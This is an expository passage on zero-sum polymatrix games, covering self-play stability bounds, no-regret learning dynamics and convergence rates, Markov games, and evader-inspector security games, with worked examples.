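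Each raider holds back only because of the other, since he could gain 1 on his edge with the defender if that edge were the whole game. MacQueen and Wright call an equilibrium γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ on any single edge taken alone. Here γ is 1. If the edges are constant-sum, whatever a neighbour gains by deviating on a shared edge, the player loses, so her vulnerability is at most γ times the number of her neighbours. The defender has two neighbours and a vulnerability of 2, so she reaches the bound. If γ is 0, each equilibrium strategy is as safe as in a two-player zero-sum game. In the cyclic game, the equilibrium with three fair coins has γ = 0, and the one with three heads has γ = 2.

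The bound also extends to games that are only close to polymatrix form. Suppose an n-player game is at distance δ, as defined earlier, from a constant-sum polymatrix game, and every 2nδ-approximate equilibrium of the polymatrix game is γ-subgame stable. Then the marginal strategies of any coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game have a vulnerability of at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ. They also form a 2(n + 1)δ-approximate equilibrium of the original game.

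Few games of interest are that close to polymatrix form over all strategies, but the bound needs to hold only for the strategies that self-play reaches. MacQueen and Wright give the example of a small card game in which one player holds a bad card and wins the pot only if both opponents fold. That player's payoff depends jointly on what both opponents do, so the game is not polymatrix. But folding a good card is never worthwhile, and without those folds the game is exactly polymatrix.

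They tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two rounds of betting, and one private and one public card. They trained strategies by self-play 900 times from random starting points, in 30 groups of 30, with CFR+, a standard poker algorithm. For each group, they then used a fitting procedure to search for a nearby constant-sum polymatrix game. The games it found had average values of δ = 0.009 and γ = 0.004. The resulting bound was between 1.9 and 3.1 times the largest vulnerability they measured when strategies from the same group played each other.

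This is a fairly mild test, because all the opponents came from the same algorithm, and the bound doesn't cover a player who bets quite differently. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play does well in multiplayer Texas hold 'em for the same reason, namely that good players stay in a region where the game is nearly polymatrix and subgame stable. They couldn't check this because the game is too large.

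In a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, their method correctly predicted failure. One player sees a card and has to signal it to two others, and all three win 1 if both respond correctly. Players trained in different runs of self-play learned opposite meanings for the signals, and they lost the entire payoff of 1 when they played together. The fitting procedure could not find a better fit than a game that pays everyone 0.5 in every outcome, so δ was 0.5 and the bound was 1.

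The experiments also revised an older finding about Leduc poker. In 2010, Abou Risk and Szafron found that after 100 million iterations of self-play with the original CFR algorithm, some player could still gain 0.130 by switching strategies. In all 30 of MacQueen and Wright's runs, the gain was at most 0.017 after 10,000 iterations. Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, later reduced it to 0.004 with CFR+, and to 0.001 with an algorithm trained to keep the players' strategies uncorrelated.

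Sychrovský and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't need polymatrix structure. After enough rounds of low-regret play, any player can gain at most about 2M√(2ε) by leaving the average strategies, where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and ε measures how far the joint play is from independent play. Low correlation is sufficient but not necessary for an approximate equilibrium. In the cyclic game, the referee who chooses between HHH and TTT creates strong correlation (ε = ln 4), but the marginal strategies are an exact equilibrium.

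Playing close to an equilibrium still doesn't protect a player from unfamiliar opponents. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several self-play methods on two simple symmetric zero-sum games. None of the methods consistently secured an equal share, meaning a payoff of at least 0, even against opponents who never adapted. In the game with several equilibria, the same method could reach different equilibria in different runs, including some that did badly against the actual opponents.

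## Reaching equilibrium by repeated play

Solving the linear program requires someone to know every payoff in the game. Players who see only their own payoffs can still find an equilibrium by playing the game many times and shifting towards the actions that have done well. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, although their current strategies may circle around it for ever.

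### Regret and multiplicative weights

Suppose the players meet for T rounds. In round t, player i uses the mixed strategy xᵢᵗ and afterwards learns what each of her actions would have earned on average against the others' strategies. Her regret is

Regᵢ(T) = max over r of Σₜ pᵢ(r, x₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ pᵢ(xᵗ),

where both sums run over the T rounds. This is how much more she would have earned with the best single fixed action. A learning rule is called no-regret if Regᵢ(T)/T goes to 0 whatever the other players do.

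Always choosing the action with the best record so far is not a no-regret rule. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every move and win every round, while one of the two actions, played every round, would have at least broken even. To guarantee no regret, the player has to randomise and change her probabilities gradually.

The multiplicative-weights rule does both. The player starts by giving each of her m actions a weight of 1. In each round she plays the actions with probabilities proportional to their weights, then multiplies the weight of each action r by exp(η·payoff of r), where η is a small positive step size.

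A short calculation bounds her regret. Let her payoffs lie in an interval of width L. In each round her total weight grows by the average of exp(η·payoff) under her current strategy. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most exp(η·(what she earns) + η²L²/8). The total weight starts at m, so after T rounds it is at most m·exp(η·(total earned) + η²L²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best action, exp(η·(best action's total)). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

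Regᵢ(T) ≤ (ln m)/η + ηL²T/8.

The step size η = √(8 ln m / T)/L minimises the bound, giving L√(T ln m / 2). Regret therefore grows at most like √T, and regret per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The bound holds whatever the other players do.

### Why average strategies approach an equilibrium

Let x̄ be the profile in which every player uses the average of her strategies over the T rounds.

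1. Payoffs are pairwise, so an action r earns player i as much against x̄ as it earned on average over the rounds.
2. Her best reply to x̄ therefore earns 1/T times the sum of what she actually earned and her regret.
3. Add this up over all players. What they actually earned sums to zero in every round, so the best-reply payoffs against x̄ add up to (Reg₁(T) + … + Regₙ(T))/T.

In a zero-sum game, that sum is the total gain from switching. If no player's regret exceeds g(T), the total gain at x̄ is at most n·g(T)/T, and so is each player's gain. Cai and Daskalakis proved the theorem in this form. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had already shown that average strategies converge when every edge is zero-sum, but their proof used a fixed-point theorem, which the calculation above avoids. The theorem is also a version of the earlier theorem about shared signals, because the record of play is an approximate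 coarse correlated equilibrium.

In the cyclic game, where three players each want to match one neighbour and differ from the other, an action's payoff is between −2 and 2, so L = 4. With m = 2, each player's regret is at most 4√(T ln 2 / 2), or about 2.35√T. The error is at most 7.06/√T, a bound that falls to 0.1 after 4,991 rounds and to 0.01 after about half a million.

These figures assume that each player starts with equal weights on all actions. In this game, it is already an equilibrium for all three players to choose between their two actions with equal probability, so they would never change their strategies. If they start with unequal weights, ln m in the bound becomes ln(1/p), where p is the smallest starting probability of any action. With p = 0.1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 16,600 rounds.

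### Why current play circles

To see what the players do from round to round, describe each one by her bias, the probability that she shows heads minus the probability that she shows tails. Let u, v and w be the biases of a, b and c. The expected payoff from matching a neighbour is the product of the two biases, so a earns u(v − w), b earns v(w − u) and c earns w(u − v). If each player changes her bias in proportion to what she would gain from the change, the biases move at the rates Gx, where x = (u, v, w) and

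```
        0    1   −1
G  =   −1    0    1
        1   −1    0
```

G is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0, i√3 and −i√3. The eigenvalue 0 has eigenvector (1, 1, 1), which gives the direction of the line of equilibria, where all three biases are equal. The other two eigenvalues describe a rotation around that line, so the players circle it once every 2π/√3 ≈ 3.6 units of time without getting any closer to it.

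Players who move in steps do worse. A plain gradient step replaces x with x + ηGx. The change ηGx is at right angles to x's offset from the line, so the step follows the tangent of the circle and ends outside it. Each step multiplies the distance from the line by √(1 + 3η²). With η = 0.1, 100 steps multiply it by 1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 4.4.

An optimistic step uses a forecast. It assumes that payoffs will change again as they have just changed, and so it replaces Gxᵗ with Gxᵗ + (Gxᵗ − Gxᵗ⁻¹):

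xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + 2ηGxᵗ − ηGxᵗ⁻¹.

In the plane of rotation, G acts like multiplication by i√3, so solutions of the form zᵗ satisfy z² = (1 + 2iq)z − iq, with q = √3·η. For η = 0.1, the larger root has |z|² = (1 + √(1 − 4q²))/2 ≈ 0.969, so the distance to equilibrium shrinks by about 1.6 per cent a step. After 100 steps from a standing start, 21 per cent of the distance remains. Both results hold only while every bias stays between −1 and 1, because the probability of heads must lie between 0 and 1.

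### Conserved quantities

Multiplicative weights respects those limits, but it circles too. If the steps are very small, a's probability of heads, α, changes at a rate proportional to α(1 − α)(β − γ), where β and γ are the probabilities of b and c. The other two players' rates follow the same pattern around the cycle. Two products then stay constant for ever:

αβγ  and  (1 − α)(1 − β)(1 − γ).

The logarithm of the first changes at a rate proportional to the sum of (1 − α)(β − γ) and its two counterparts, and this sum is always 0. The same argument applies to the second.

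Suppose the players start by showing heads with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The product of these probabilities is 0.225, and the product of the corresponding tails probabilities is 0.025. Their cube roots are 0.608 and 0.292. In an equilibrium all three players show heads with the same probability p, so the cube roots would be p and 1 − p and would add up to 1. Here they add up to 0.90, so the players can never reach an equilibrium or come close to one.

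In larger games, the conserved quantity is the Fenchel coupling, which measures how far the current strategies are from a given equilibrium. For multiplicative weights, it is the sum of the players' relative entropies. It is conserved only if the game has an equilibrium in which every player uses all her actions.

Ota and Fujimoto (2025), in *The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games*, derive this law from mechanics. Physicists describe a frictionless system by its positions, its momenta and a function of both, the Hamiltonian, which determines how they change. Here the positions are the players' strategies and the momenta are their cumulative payoffs. Bailey and Piliouras had already suggested this pairing but, according to Ota and Fujimoto, did not find the Hamiltonian. It is the total payoff the players would get if each used the strategy determined by her cumulative payoffs against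 the others' positions. Along the actual path of play, that strategy is the same as the player's position, so the Hamiltonian equals the total payoff of the game, which is 0.

By Noether's theorem, every symmetry of a Hamiltonian gives a conserved quantity. Adding the same number to all of a player's cumulative payoffs does not change her strategy, and the quantity conserved by this symmetry is the sum of her probabilities, which stays at 1. A less obvious symmetry gives conservation of the Fenchel coupling. The theorem for polymatrix games assumes that every edge is zero-sum. The rewriting described earlier achieves this up to constants, which do not affect how the players learn.

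Ota and Fujimoto then add friction by having each player respond to her neighbours' current strategies plus a multiple of those strategies' rate of change. The Fenchel coupling now falls over time, and play converges to an equilibrium, again provided that some equilibrium uses every action. In their simulation of the cyclic game, the paths circle the line of equilibria without friction and reach it with friction. In the limit of small steps, optimistic learning is equivalent to adding this friction.

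Without such a correction, steps of ordinary size add energy, as the plain gradient steps did. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) show this in *Optimism Without Regularization* for fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to her opponent's past play. Their energy function is the sum of the players' best cumulative payoffs, which in a zero-sum game equals their total regret. This energy stays constant in continuous time but can only rise in discrete rounds. In two-by-two games, it grows no faster than √T over T rounds.

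Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that if the players count the latest round twice, the total regret stays below a fixed constant in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Their simulations of games with 15 actions per player show the same pattern. If the players instead move in turn, the regret in matching pennies still grows at least as fast as √T from almost every starting point.

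### From one-number games to whole networks

Proving that a learning rule converges on a large network can be as simple as proving that it converges on two-player games. In *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games*, Xue and Bailey (2026) consider games in which two players each choose any real number, u and v, and the first wins a·u·v from the second. They prove that a gradient-based learning rule that converges on all of these games also converges on every network of zero-sum edges in which the players' choices are unrestricted.

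The proof stacks all edge payoffs into one matrix G, as before. Because G is skew-symmetric, a rotation of the coordinates turns it into separate two-by-two blocks

```
  0    ω
 −ω    0
```

and possibly some zeros. Each block is a one-number game with a = ω. If all players use the same rule with the same coefficients, the rule splits up in the same way, so learning on the network is really a set of one-number games running side by side. If the rule converges on the game of size a whenever the step size is at most f(a), where f never increases, it converges on the network whenever the step size is at most f of the largest ω. For the worst starting point, the distance that remains after any number of steps is exactly that of the worst block.

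The cyclic game has a single block, with ω = √3. Optimistic gradient steps converge if the step size η is below 1/(√3·ω), which is 1/3 in this game. Four players in a line who play matching pennies with their neighbours give two blocks, with ω ≈ 1.62 and ω ≈ 0.62. The block with the larger ω limits η to about 0.36, but the other block converges more slowly and so determines how long the players need. With η = 0.1, 100 optimistic steps leave 26 per cent of the initial distance to equilibrium in the first block and 83 per cent in the second.

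Xue and Bailey stress that the theorem does not apply when players choose probabilities. A rotation mixes the players' choices together, so in the new coordinates the requirement that each probability lie between 0 and 1 can no longer be split into separate requirements for each block. The theorem does not cover multiplicative weights either.

Restricting the biases can change the equilibria. In the earlier path game, a always shows heads, b wants to differ from a and match c, and c wants to differ from b. With unrestricted biases, the only equilibrium has b tossing a fair coin and c always showing heads. The other equilibria, in which b favours tails, exist only because c's probability of showing heads cannot exceed 1.

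Xue and Bailey suggest a possible way round this. Several analyses of learning with probabilities first show which actions the players end up using, then study play among those actions alone, where the limits no longer matter. Xue and Bailey's decomposition might help with the second step, but they do not claim to have proved this.

### Making current play converge

A player who uses a learning rule to choose real actions cares about her current strategy, so an average over past rounds is no use to her unless she plays it. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that she play the average.

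Each player runs a learning rule privately. In round t the rule recommends a strategy, but she plays the average of its recommendations so far. The rule needs to know what her actions would have earned against the others' recommended strategies, which nobody has played. She can work this out. Let ūᵗ be the list of payoffs that her actions earn against the others' averages in round t. Payoffs are pairwise, so ūᵗ is the average of the payoff lists against all their recommendations up to t, and the latest list is

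uᵗ = t·ūᵗ − (t − 1)·ūᵗ⁻¹.

For example, suppose b's rule recommends heads in round 1 and tails in round 2. In round 2, b plays the average of the two, choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Player a doubles the payoffs she sees in that round and subtracts those of round 1 to get her payoffs against tails. The private rules therefore run exactly as they would if the players followed them directly, without any communication between the players, and the strategies they play are the averages of the rules' recommendations.

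Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice, the method gives an error of at most

(ln m₁ + … + ln mₙ)/(ηT)  with η ≤ 1/(2(n − 1))

in every round T, if player i has mᵢ actions and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The error shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T because each player's forecast is wrong only to the extent that her neighbours have moved. The regret bound for this rule rewards movement, and the reward is large enough to cancel the errors. For the cyclic game, after rescaling its payoffs, the error is at most 33.3/T. An error of 0.1 takes 333 rounds instead of 4,991.

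The method depends on every player using it. If a neighbour plays something other than her average, the error in the reconstructed payoffs can grow with t. Cai, Luo and colleagues suggest that each player track her regret and switch to a standard no-regret rule if that regret grows faster than it could if everyone used the method. Averages also react slowly. After 1,000 rounds, a new recommendation moves the average a player plays only a thousandth of the way towards it.

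Players often see only the payoff of the action they took (bandit feedback), so they cannot compute uᵗ directly. The modified method holds the strategy fixed for a long block of rounds, mixes in a little random exploration, and estimates the payoff of every action from the results. The length of block t is proportional to t⁴, so block t ends after about t⁵ rounds, when the error is about 1/t. After T rounds the error is therefore of order T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, and halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. This is slow, but the best earlier rates were T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) on average, and they applied only to two-player games.

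Optimistic methods can also work without averaging, but not equally well. Optimistic gradient steps bring current play in two-player zero-sum games to an error of order 1/√T, and faster variants that keep pulling play back towards its starting point reach 1/T. Optimistic multiplicative weights has excellent averages, but its current play can be arbitrarily slow to settle. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, study two-by-two games in which the row player's losses are:

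| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

In equilibrium the row player chooses Bottom with probability δ/(1 + δ). A 2024 paper showed that at some point after about 1/δ rounds, current play is far from equilibrium by an amount that does not shrink with δ. The new paper proves that it stays that far away for about another 1/δ rounds. The players eventually converge for any fixed δ, but no single rate holds for all δ. Even the average error over T rounds can shrink as slowly as 1/ln T. The error in the best round so far shrinks faster, and is of order T^(−1/6) in two-by-two games whose equilibrium is mixed. The 2024 result suggests that convergence is slow because the rule adds up all past payoffs and needs a long time to offset old ones.

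A third approach adds an entropy bonus to every player's payoff, which steers play towards a quantal response equilibrium. The usual version sets the size of the bonus according to the number of rounds planned, so the guarantee covers only the final round. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that such a guarantee is easy to get, because the players could run any no-regret rule and play their average strategies in the final round.

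Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, collect many of these rates for zero-sum polymatrix games. Together with the results on averaging they give the following picture, up to logarithmic factors and for a target error ε:

| Method | What gets close to equilibrium | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule with regret of order √T | average play | 1/ε² |
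| Optimistic multiplicative weights | average play | 1/ε |
| The same, with the average on display | play in every later round | 1/ε |
| The same, with an entropy bonus | play in the final round | 1/ε |
| Ordinary multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus | play in the final round | 1/ε⁴ |
| Optimistic gradient steps | the best round so far | 1/ε² |
| Average on display, bandit feedback | play in every later round | 1/ε⁵ |

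### Games with states

So far, the players have played the same game in every round. In a Markov game, the payoffs depend on the current state, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. Each player therefore has to weigh her current payoff against the value of the next state.

Today's payoffs can still come from edge games, but every player's future payoff depends on the next state. If the next state depends on whether players b and c choose the same action, then player a's total payoff contains a joint effect of b and c. The game is then no longer polymatrix, even if today's payoffs are.

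Park and colleagues show exactly when a game whose state changes between rounds keeps its pairwise structure. With more than two players, the probability of each next state must be a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action, and every player with such a term must be a neighbour of everyone else. The second requirement is mild, since an edge can have no payoff in the current round and exist only because of its effect on later rounds. The first means that the next state can be generated by picking one player at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and using only that player's action. If no player neighbours everyone, the next state cannot depend on anyone's action.

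One example is a fashion game in which players wear light or dark colours. Conformists want to match their neighbours and the current trend, and rebels want to differ from both. In each round, a randomly chosen influencer's colour shifts the trend. On an edge between a conformist and a rebel, exactly one player gets the match or mismatch she wants, so these edges are constant-sum. The payoff from the trend depends only on a player's own colour and the state, so a passive player can receive the opposite payoff.

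If the game lasts a fixed number of stages, backward induction solves it:

1. In the last stage there is no tomorrow. The game in each state is an ordinary zero-sum polymatrix game, so the three-line linear program finds an equilibrium and every player's payoff in it.
2. In the stage before, add the expected value of the next state to today's payoffs. A neighbour's influence on the next state goes on the edge with that neighbour, and a player's own influence can be divided among her edges. The players' values add up to zero in every state, so the new game is again zero-sum and polymatrix.
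3. Solve it, and continue back to the first stage.

A game with 10 stages and 5 states takes 50 linear programs. If each one is solved to within an error of ε, the errors add up to at most 10ε over the whole game.

Which equilibrium the solver returns now matters more than it did in a single game. Suppose c can stop and receive 1/2 from a, or go on to the path game. In the path game c's payoff is 2t − 1, where t is b's probability of tails, and t can be anything from 1/2 to 1 in equilibrium. So c goes on if the solver returns t above 3/4 and stops if t is below 3/4. Either choice can occur in an equilibrium of the whole game.

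Learning rules can replace the linear programs. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, prove that the marginal strategies of a coarse correlated equilibrium still form a Nash equilibrium when one player controls the transitions in each state, even if the interaction graph changes with the state. They show that this can fail when a state has two or more controllers. Park and colleagues' condition allows several controllers and preserves the property because the effects of their actions are additive.

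### Games without a last stage

When a game has no last stage, players usually discount the future, so that a payoff tomorrow is worth, say, half as much as one today. The natural goal is a stationary equilibrium, in which every player's strategy depends only on the current state. Park and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. This holds even for approximate equilibria with a certain fixed error, and even for coarse correlated equilibria. It applies to every network that contains a triangle or a line of four players.

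Earlier work had shown that stationary equilibria are hard to find in two-player turn-taking games with unrestricted payoffs. The proof again adds a passive player, which makes such a game zero-sum. This would usually break the polymatrix form in a one-shot game, but when players take turns, only one acts in each state, so the passive player's payoff there depends on one action alone. Every state therefore passes the pairwise test, and the hardness comes entirely from how the states are linked.

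The only connected networks to which this hardness result does not apply are stars in which the central player controls the transitions. Only her future payoffs then affect any decision, because nobody else can influence the next state. Her equilibrium payoff is unique, as in a two-player zero-sum game, even when the outer players' payoffs are not. Each backward step therefore shrinks any error by the discount factor, and repeating it converges to a stationary equilibrium. Park and colleagues also prove that fictitious play reaches a stationary equilibrium on a star, as long as play keeps returning to every state.

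On other networks, players can use nonstationary strategies, which depend on the stage as well as the state. With a discount factor of 1/2, the stages after the tenth contribute at most 1/1024 of the largest possible total, so backward induction over ten stages gives a good approximate equilibrium.

Ma's method for games with a fixed number of stages updates the strategies for all stages and states together, instead of solving one stage at a time. It uses optimistic multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus, and slowly adjusts its estimates of future values. The strategies in its last iteration have an error of at most ε after about N²H³ ln A/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors, for N players, H stages and at most A actions per player. The dependence on H and ε matches the best comparable result for two players. The players need to know all payoffs and transition probabilities, and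 to reveal their strategies to each other after every iteration.

Ma tested the method on ten random games with three players, five stages, two states and two actions. With the same number of updates, it reached almost the same accuracy as a version of backward induction that uses a learning rule instead of linear programs. Each run took between 200,000 and 20 million iterations, depending on the size of the entropy bonus. Ten linear programs would solve any of these games exactly, so for games this small the method is more useful as a model of players who adapt to each other than as a way to compute an equilibrium.

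## Modelling a security problem: evaders and inspectors

Most of the games solved so far are built from matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Cai and colleagues describe a game of evaders and inspectors with the same conflict. An inspector wants to choose the same exit as a smuggler, and the smuggler wants to choose a different one.

### The game

Several evaders want to leave an area with many exits. Each exit lies in the district of exactly one inspector. At the same time, each evader picks any exit and each inspector picks one exit in her own district to watch. If an evader leaves by a watched exit, its inspector wins 1; otherwise the evader wins 1. Every evader shares an edge with every inspector, and there are no other edges.

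With two inspectors, A and B, an evader's choice leads to one of four results. The evader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| The evader leaves by | Edge with A | Edge with B |
|---|---|---|
| an unwatched exit of A's | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a watched exit of A's | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| an unwatched exit of B's | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| a watched exit of B's | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, because the evader starts with one unit and either keeps it or loses it to the inspector who catches him. The total payoff therefore always equals the number of evaders. But the payoffs on the edge with A add up to 1 when the evader uses one of A's exits and 0 when he uses one of B's, so that edge is not constant-sum, and neither is the edge with B.

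The game still passes the earlier check. The edge sums depend only on the evader's exit, so the four-cell identity holds. If he moves from one of A's exits to one of B's, the edge sum with A falls by 1 and the edge sum with B rises by 1, so the total doesn't change.

### Rewriting the edges

If the evaders' reference action is one of A's exits, the payoff-preserving transformation turns the edges into:

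| The evader leaves by | Edge with A | Edge with B |
|---|---|---|
| an unwatched exit of A's | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a watched exit of A's | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| an unwatched exit of B's | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a watched exit of B's | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

The payoffs on the edge with A now always add up to 1, and those on the edge with B always add up to 0. In effect, each evader gets 1 on his edge with A, whichever exit he uses, and loses 1 to the inspector who catches him. His total is the same as before in every row, and the inspectors' payoffs have not changed. If the reference were one of B's exits, he would get the 1 on his edge with B instead.

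In the rewritten game, each evader starts with one unit and plays a separate game of hide-and-seek against every inspector, so evaders no longer seem to compete for a prize that moves between districts. Subtracting 1 from each evader's payoff on the edge with A makes every edge zero-sum and leaves the equilibria unchanged.

### Two districts, five exits, three evaders

Suppose inspector A has exits 1 and 2, inspector B has exits 3, 4 and 5, and there are three evaders. The players' payoffs always add up to 3, so a strategy profile is an equilibrium exactly when their best-reply payoffs also add up to 3. The equilibria can be found by hand.

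Let q be the probability that the inspectors watch the least-watched exit. An evader's best reply is to use that exit, which earns him 1 − q. Since the probabilities of watching the three exits add up to 1, q is at most 1/3, so the three evaders earn at least 3 · 2/3 = 2 in total with their best replies.

Now let t be the average number of evaders who use A's exits. The busier of A's two exits gets at least t/2 of them, and A can earn that much by always watching it. The busiest of B's three exits gets at least (3 − t)/3. All five best-reply payoffs together therefore come to at least

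2 + t/2 + (3 − t)/3 = 3 + t/6.

The sum can equal 3 only if t = 0 and every inequality along the way is an equality. This gives all the equilibria:

- No evader ever uses A's exits.
- B watches each of her exits with probability 1/3.
- On average, one evader uses each of B's exits.
- A watches each of her exits with probability at least 1/3, and is otherwise free to choose.

Each evader escapes with probability 2/3. B expects to catch one evader and A expects to catch none, so the expected payoffs add up to 3 · 2/3 + 1 + 0 = 3.

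Inspector A earns nothing because her district is too small. She can watch each of its two exits half the time, so the evaders prefer district B, where each exit is watched only a third of the time. In general, the evaders use the district with the most exits and escape with probability 1 − 1/D, where D is the number of exits there. If A had a third exit, the two districts would be equally attractive, and the evaders could divide themselves between them in any proportion. They would still escape with probability 2/3. The inspectors would together catch one evader on average, but each inspector's share of that payoff would depend on the equilibrium.

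### Many ways to split up

The evaders' strategies fit in a table with a row for each evader and a column for each of exits 3, 4 and 5. Each row contains one evader's probabilities, so it adds up to 1. In equilibrium every column also adds up to 1, and any table of probabilities with these row and column sums gives equilibrium strategies for the evaders. For example, all three evaders can choose uniformly at random among B's exits, or each can always use a different exit, which they can do in six ways. One evader can also always use exit 3 while the other two each choose between exits 4 and 5 with equal probability.

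Rows taken from different tables need not form an equilibrium. Suppose evaders 1, 2 and 3 use exits 3, 4 and 5 in one equilibrium and exits 4, 5 and 3 in another. If evader 1 follows the first plan and the other two follow the second, two evaders arrive at exit 3 and nobody uses exit 4. B could then catch two evaders instead of one by always watching exit 3.

Every player has a unique value here, but an evader's strategies are not equally safe. Picking at random among B's exits gives the evader a 2/3 chance of escaping whatever anyone else does, while always using exit 3 relies on B not finding out.

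B catches one evader on average, but this depends on A's strategy, even though no edge joins the two inspectors. Suppose A watches exit 1 with probability 1/3 and exit 2 with probability 2/3. This is an equilibrium strategy for her, but it makes exit 1 just as good for the evaders as any of B's exits. If all three evaders moved there, each would still escape with probability 2/3, but B would catch nobody and A would catch one evader on average. If A watched her two exits with equal probability instead, moving to exit 1 would reduce each evader's chance of escape to 1/2. The quantal response rule described earlier selects these equal probabilities because it leads to the equilibrium with the most entropy, although A has no reason to prefer them.

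### Wagons of gold

Cai and Daskalakis describe a closely related game of gold miners and thieves, with mountain paths instead of exits and gangs of thieves instead of inspectors.

An evader is like a miner with a single, indivisible unit of gold. A miner can split her gold between several wagons, but this does not change her average payoff. If she sends a third of it down each of three paths, she expects to lose as much as if she sent all of it down one of them at random.

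Miners can also ship different amounts. Suppose gang A controls two paths, gang B controls three, and the miners ship 6, 3 and 1 units of gold. By the same argument as before, all the gold goes through B's territory in equilibrium, and each of B's paths carries 10/3 units on average. Gang B waits on each of its paths with probability 1/3, so it steals 10/3 units on average and two thirds of the gold arrives. The miner with 6 units cannot always use the same path, as any evader could in the evader game, because that path would then carry more than 10/3 units.

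For further applications, Cai and Daskalakis refer to Bregman and Fokin's 1998 paper.

### When two inspectors can reach the same exit

With these payoffs, the total is constant because each exit belongs to one inspector. Suppose instead that A and B can both watch exit 3. An evader who leaves by exit 3 unseen then collects 1 from each of them, and the total is no longer constant. We can make it constant again by giving every evader 1 at the start and having him pay 1 to each inspector who catches him, but an evader whom both inspectors catch then ends up with −1.

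Adding a loss for each inspector who sees the evader suits some offences but not others. If an arrest ends the matter, being seen by a second inspector doesn't add to the evader's loss. A's presence at exit 3 then lowers his payoff by 1 if B is elsewhere and by 0 if B is there too, so his payoff fails the test for splitting into pairs. If A watches the exit with probability 1/2 and B independently with probability 1/3, they catch him with probability 2/3, but their separate chances add up to 5/6. Giving the inspectors separate districts avoids the problem, because no exit can then have more than one inspector.

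The same distinction separates easy problems from hard ones in some two-player security games. *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling et al., 2024) models an attacker and a defender who each choose a route through a network, such as the streets of Lower Manhattan. The model contains a copy of the map for each time step, so a path through the copies records where a player is and when. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps.

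If the payoff is a sum over pairs of road segments, one from each route, then the expected payoff depends only on how often each player uses each segment. These frequencies take little space to write down, and an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. If the attacker instead wins only when the defender never catches him, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. Černý and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a speeding driver, who can be fined repeatedly, and a drunk driver, whom the police do not release back onto the road.

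One of their small examples shows how the payoffs change the equilibrium. The attacker goes up or down at each of two points on his route, while the defender chooses up or down once, with probability 1/2 each, and keeps to it. If the attacker pays a fine for every meeting, all four of his routes cost him one fine on average. But if a single meeting stops him, going up once and down once always fails, because he meets her at one of the two points. In equilibrium he then goes up twice or down twice, with probability 1/2 each.

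### When the two sides value outcomes differently

In the evader game, an inspector gains exactly what an evader loses when she catches him, but the gains and losses of real attackers and defenders rarely match like this. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, state that the games in deployed security systems are not zero-sum. They cite work by Bier, who pointed out that an attacker may care about the cost of an attack or a target's propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

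Some of these differences are harmless. In their model a defender covers some targets and an attacker strikes one. Covering a target raises the defender's payoff from an attack there and lowers the attacker's. If the ratio of these two changes is the same at every target, rescaling one player's payoffs makes them equal in size. The sum of the two payoffs then depends only on which target the attacker chose, so adding a passive player who receives minus that sum makes the game zero-sum. If the ratio varies, the four-cell identity fails whenever there are at least three targets and the defender cannot cover them all.

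The cost of mounting an attack depends only on the attacker's own choice, so including it keeps the game in the class. The same is true of publicity that he gets whether or not he succeeds. Publicity that he gets only from a successful attack raises his stake at that target, and the game is then no longer in the class unless the defender's stake rises in proportion.

The four-target example in Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, fails this test clearly:

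| Target | Defender's gain from covering it | Attacker's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 1.88 |

A security game with one attacker depends less on the zero-sum condition than most games do. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that its equilibria are exchangeable even when the game is not zero-sum, although protecting against the worst case and minimising the attacker's payoff can then require different strategies. In one of their examples, with three targets and one guard, the defender minimises the attacker's payoff by covering each target with probability 1/3, but gets her own best worst case by covering them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Much of this good behaviour disappears if the attacker can strike several targets at once. The evader game avoids that difficulty by making each evader a separate player who chooses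 a single exit.

### Many inspectors or one team

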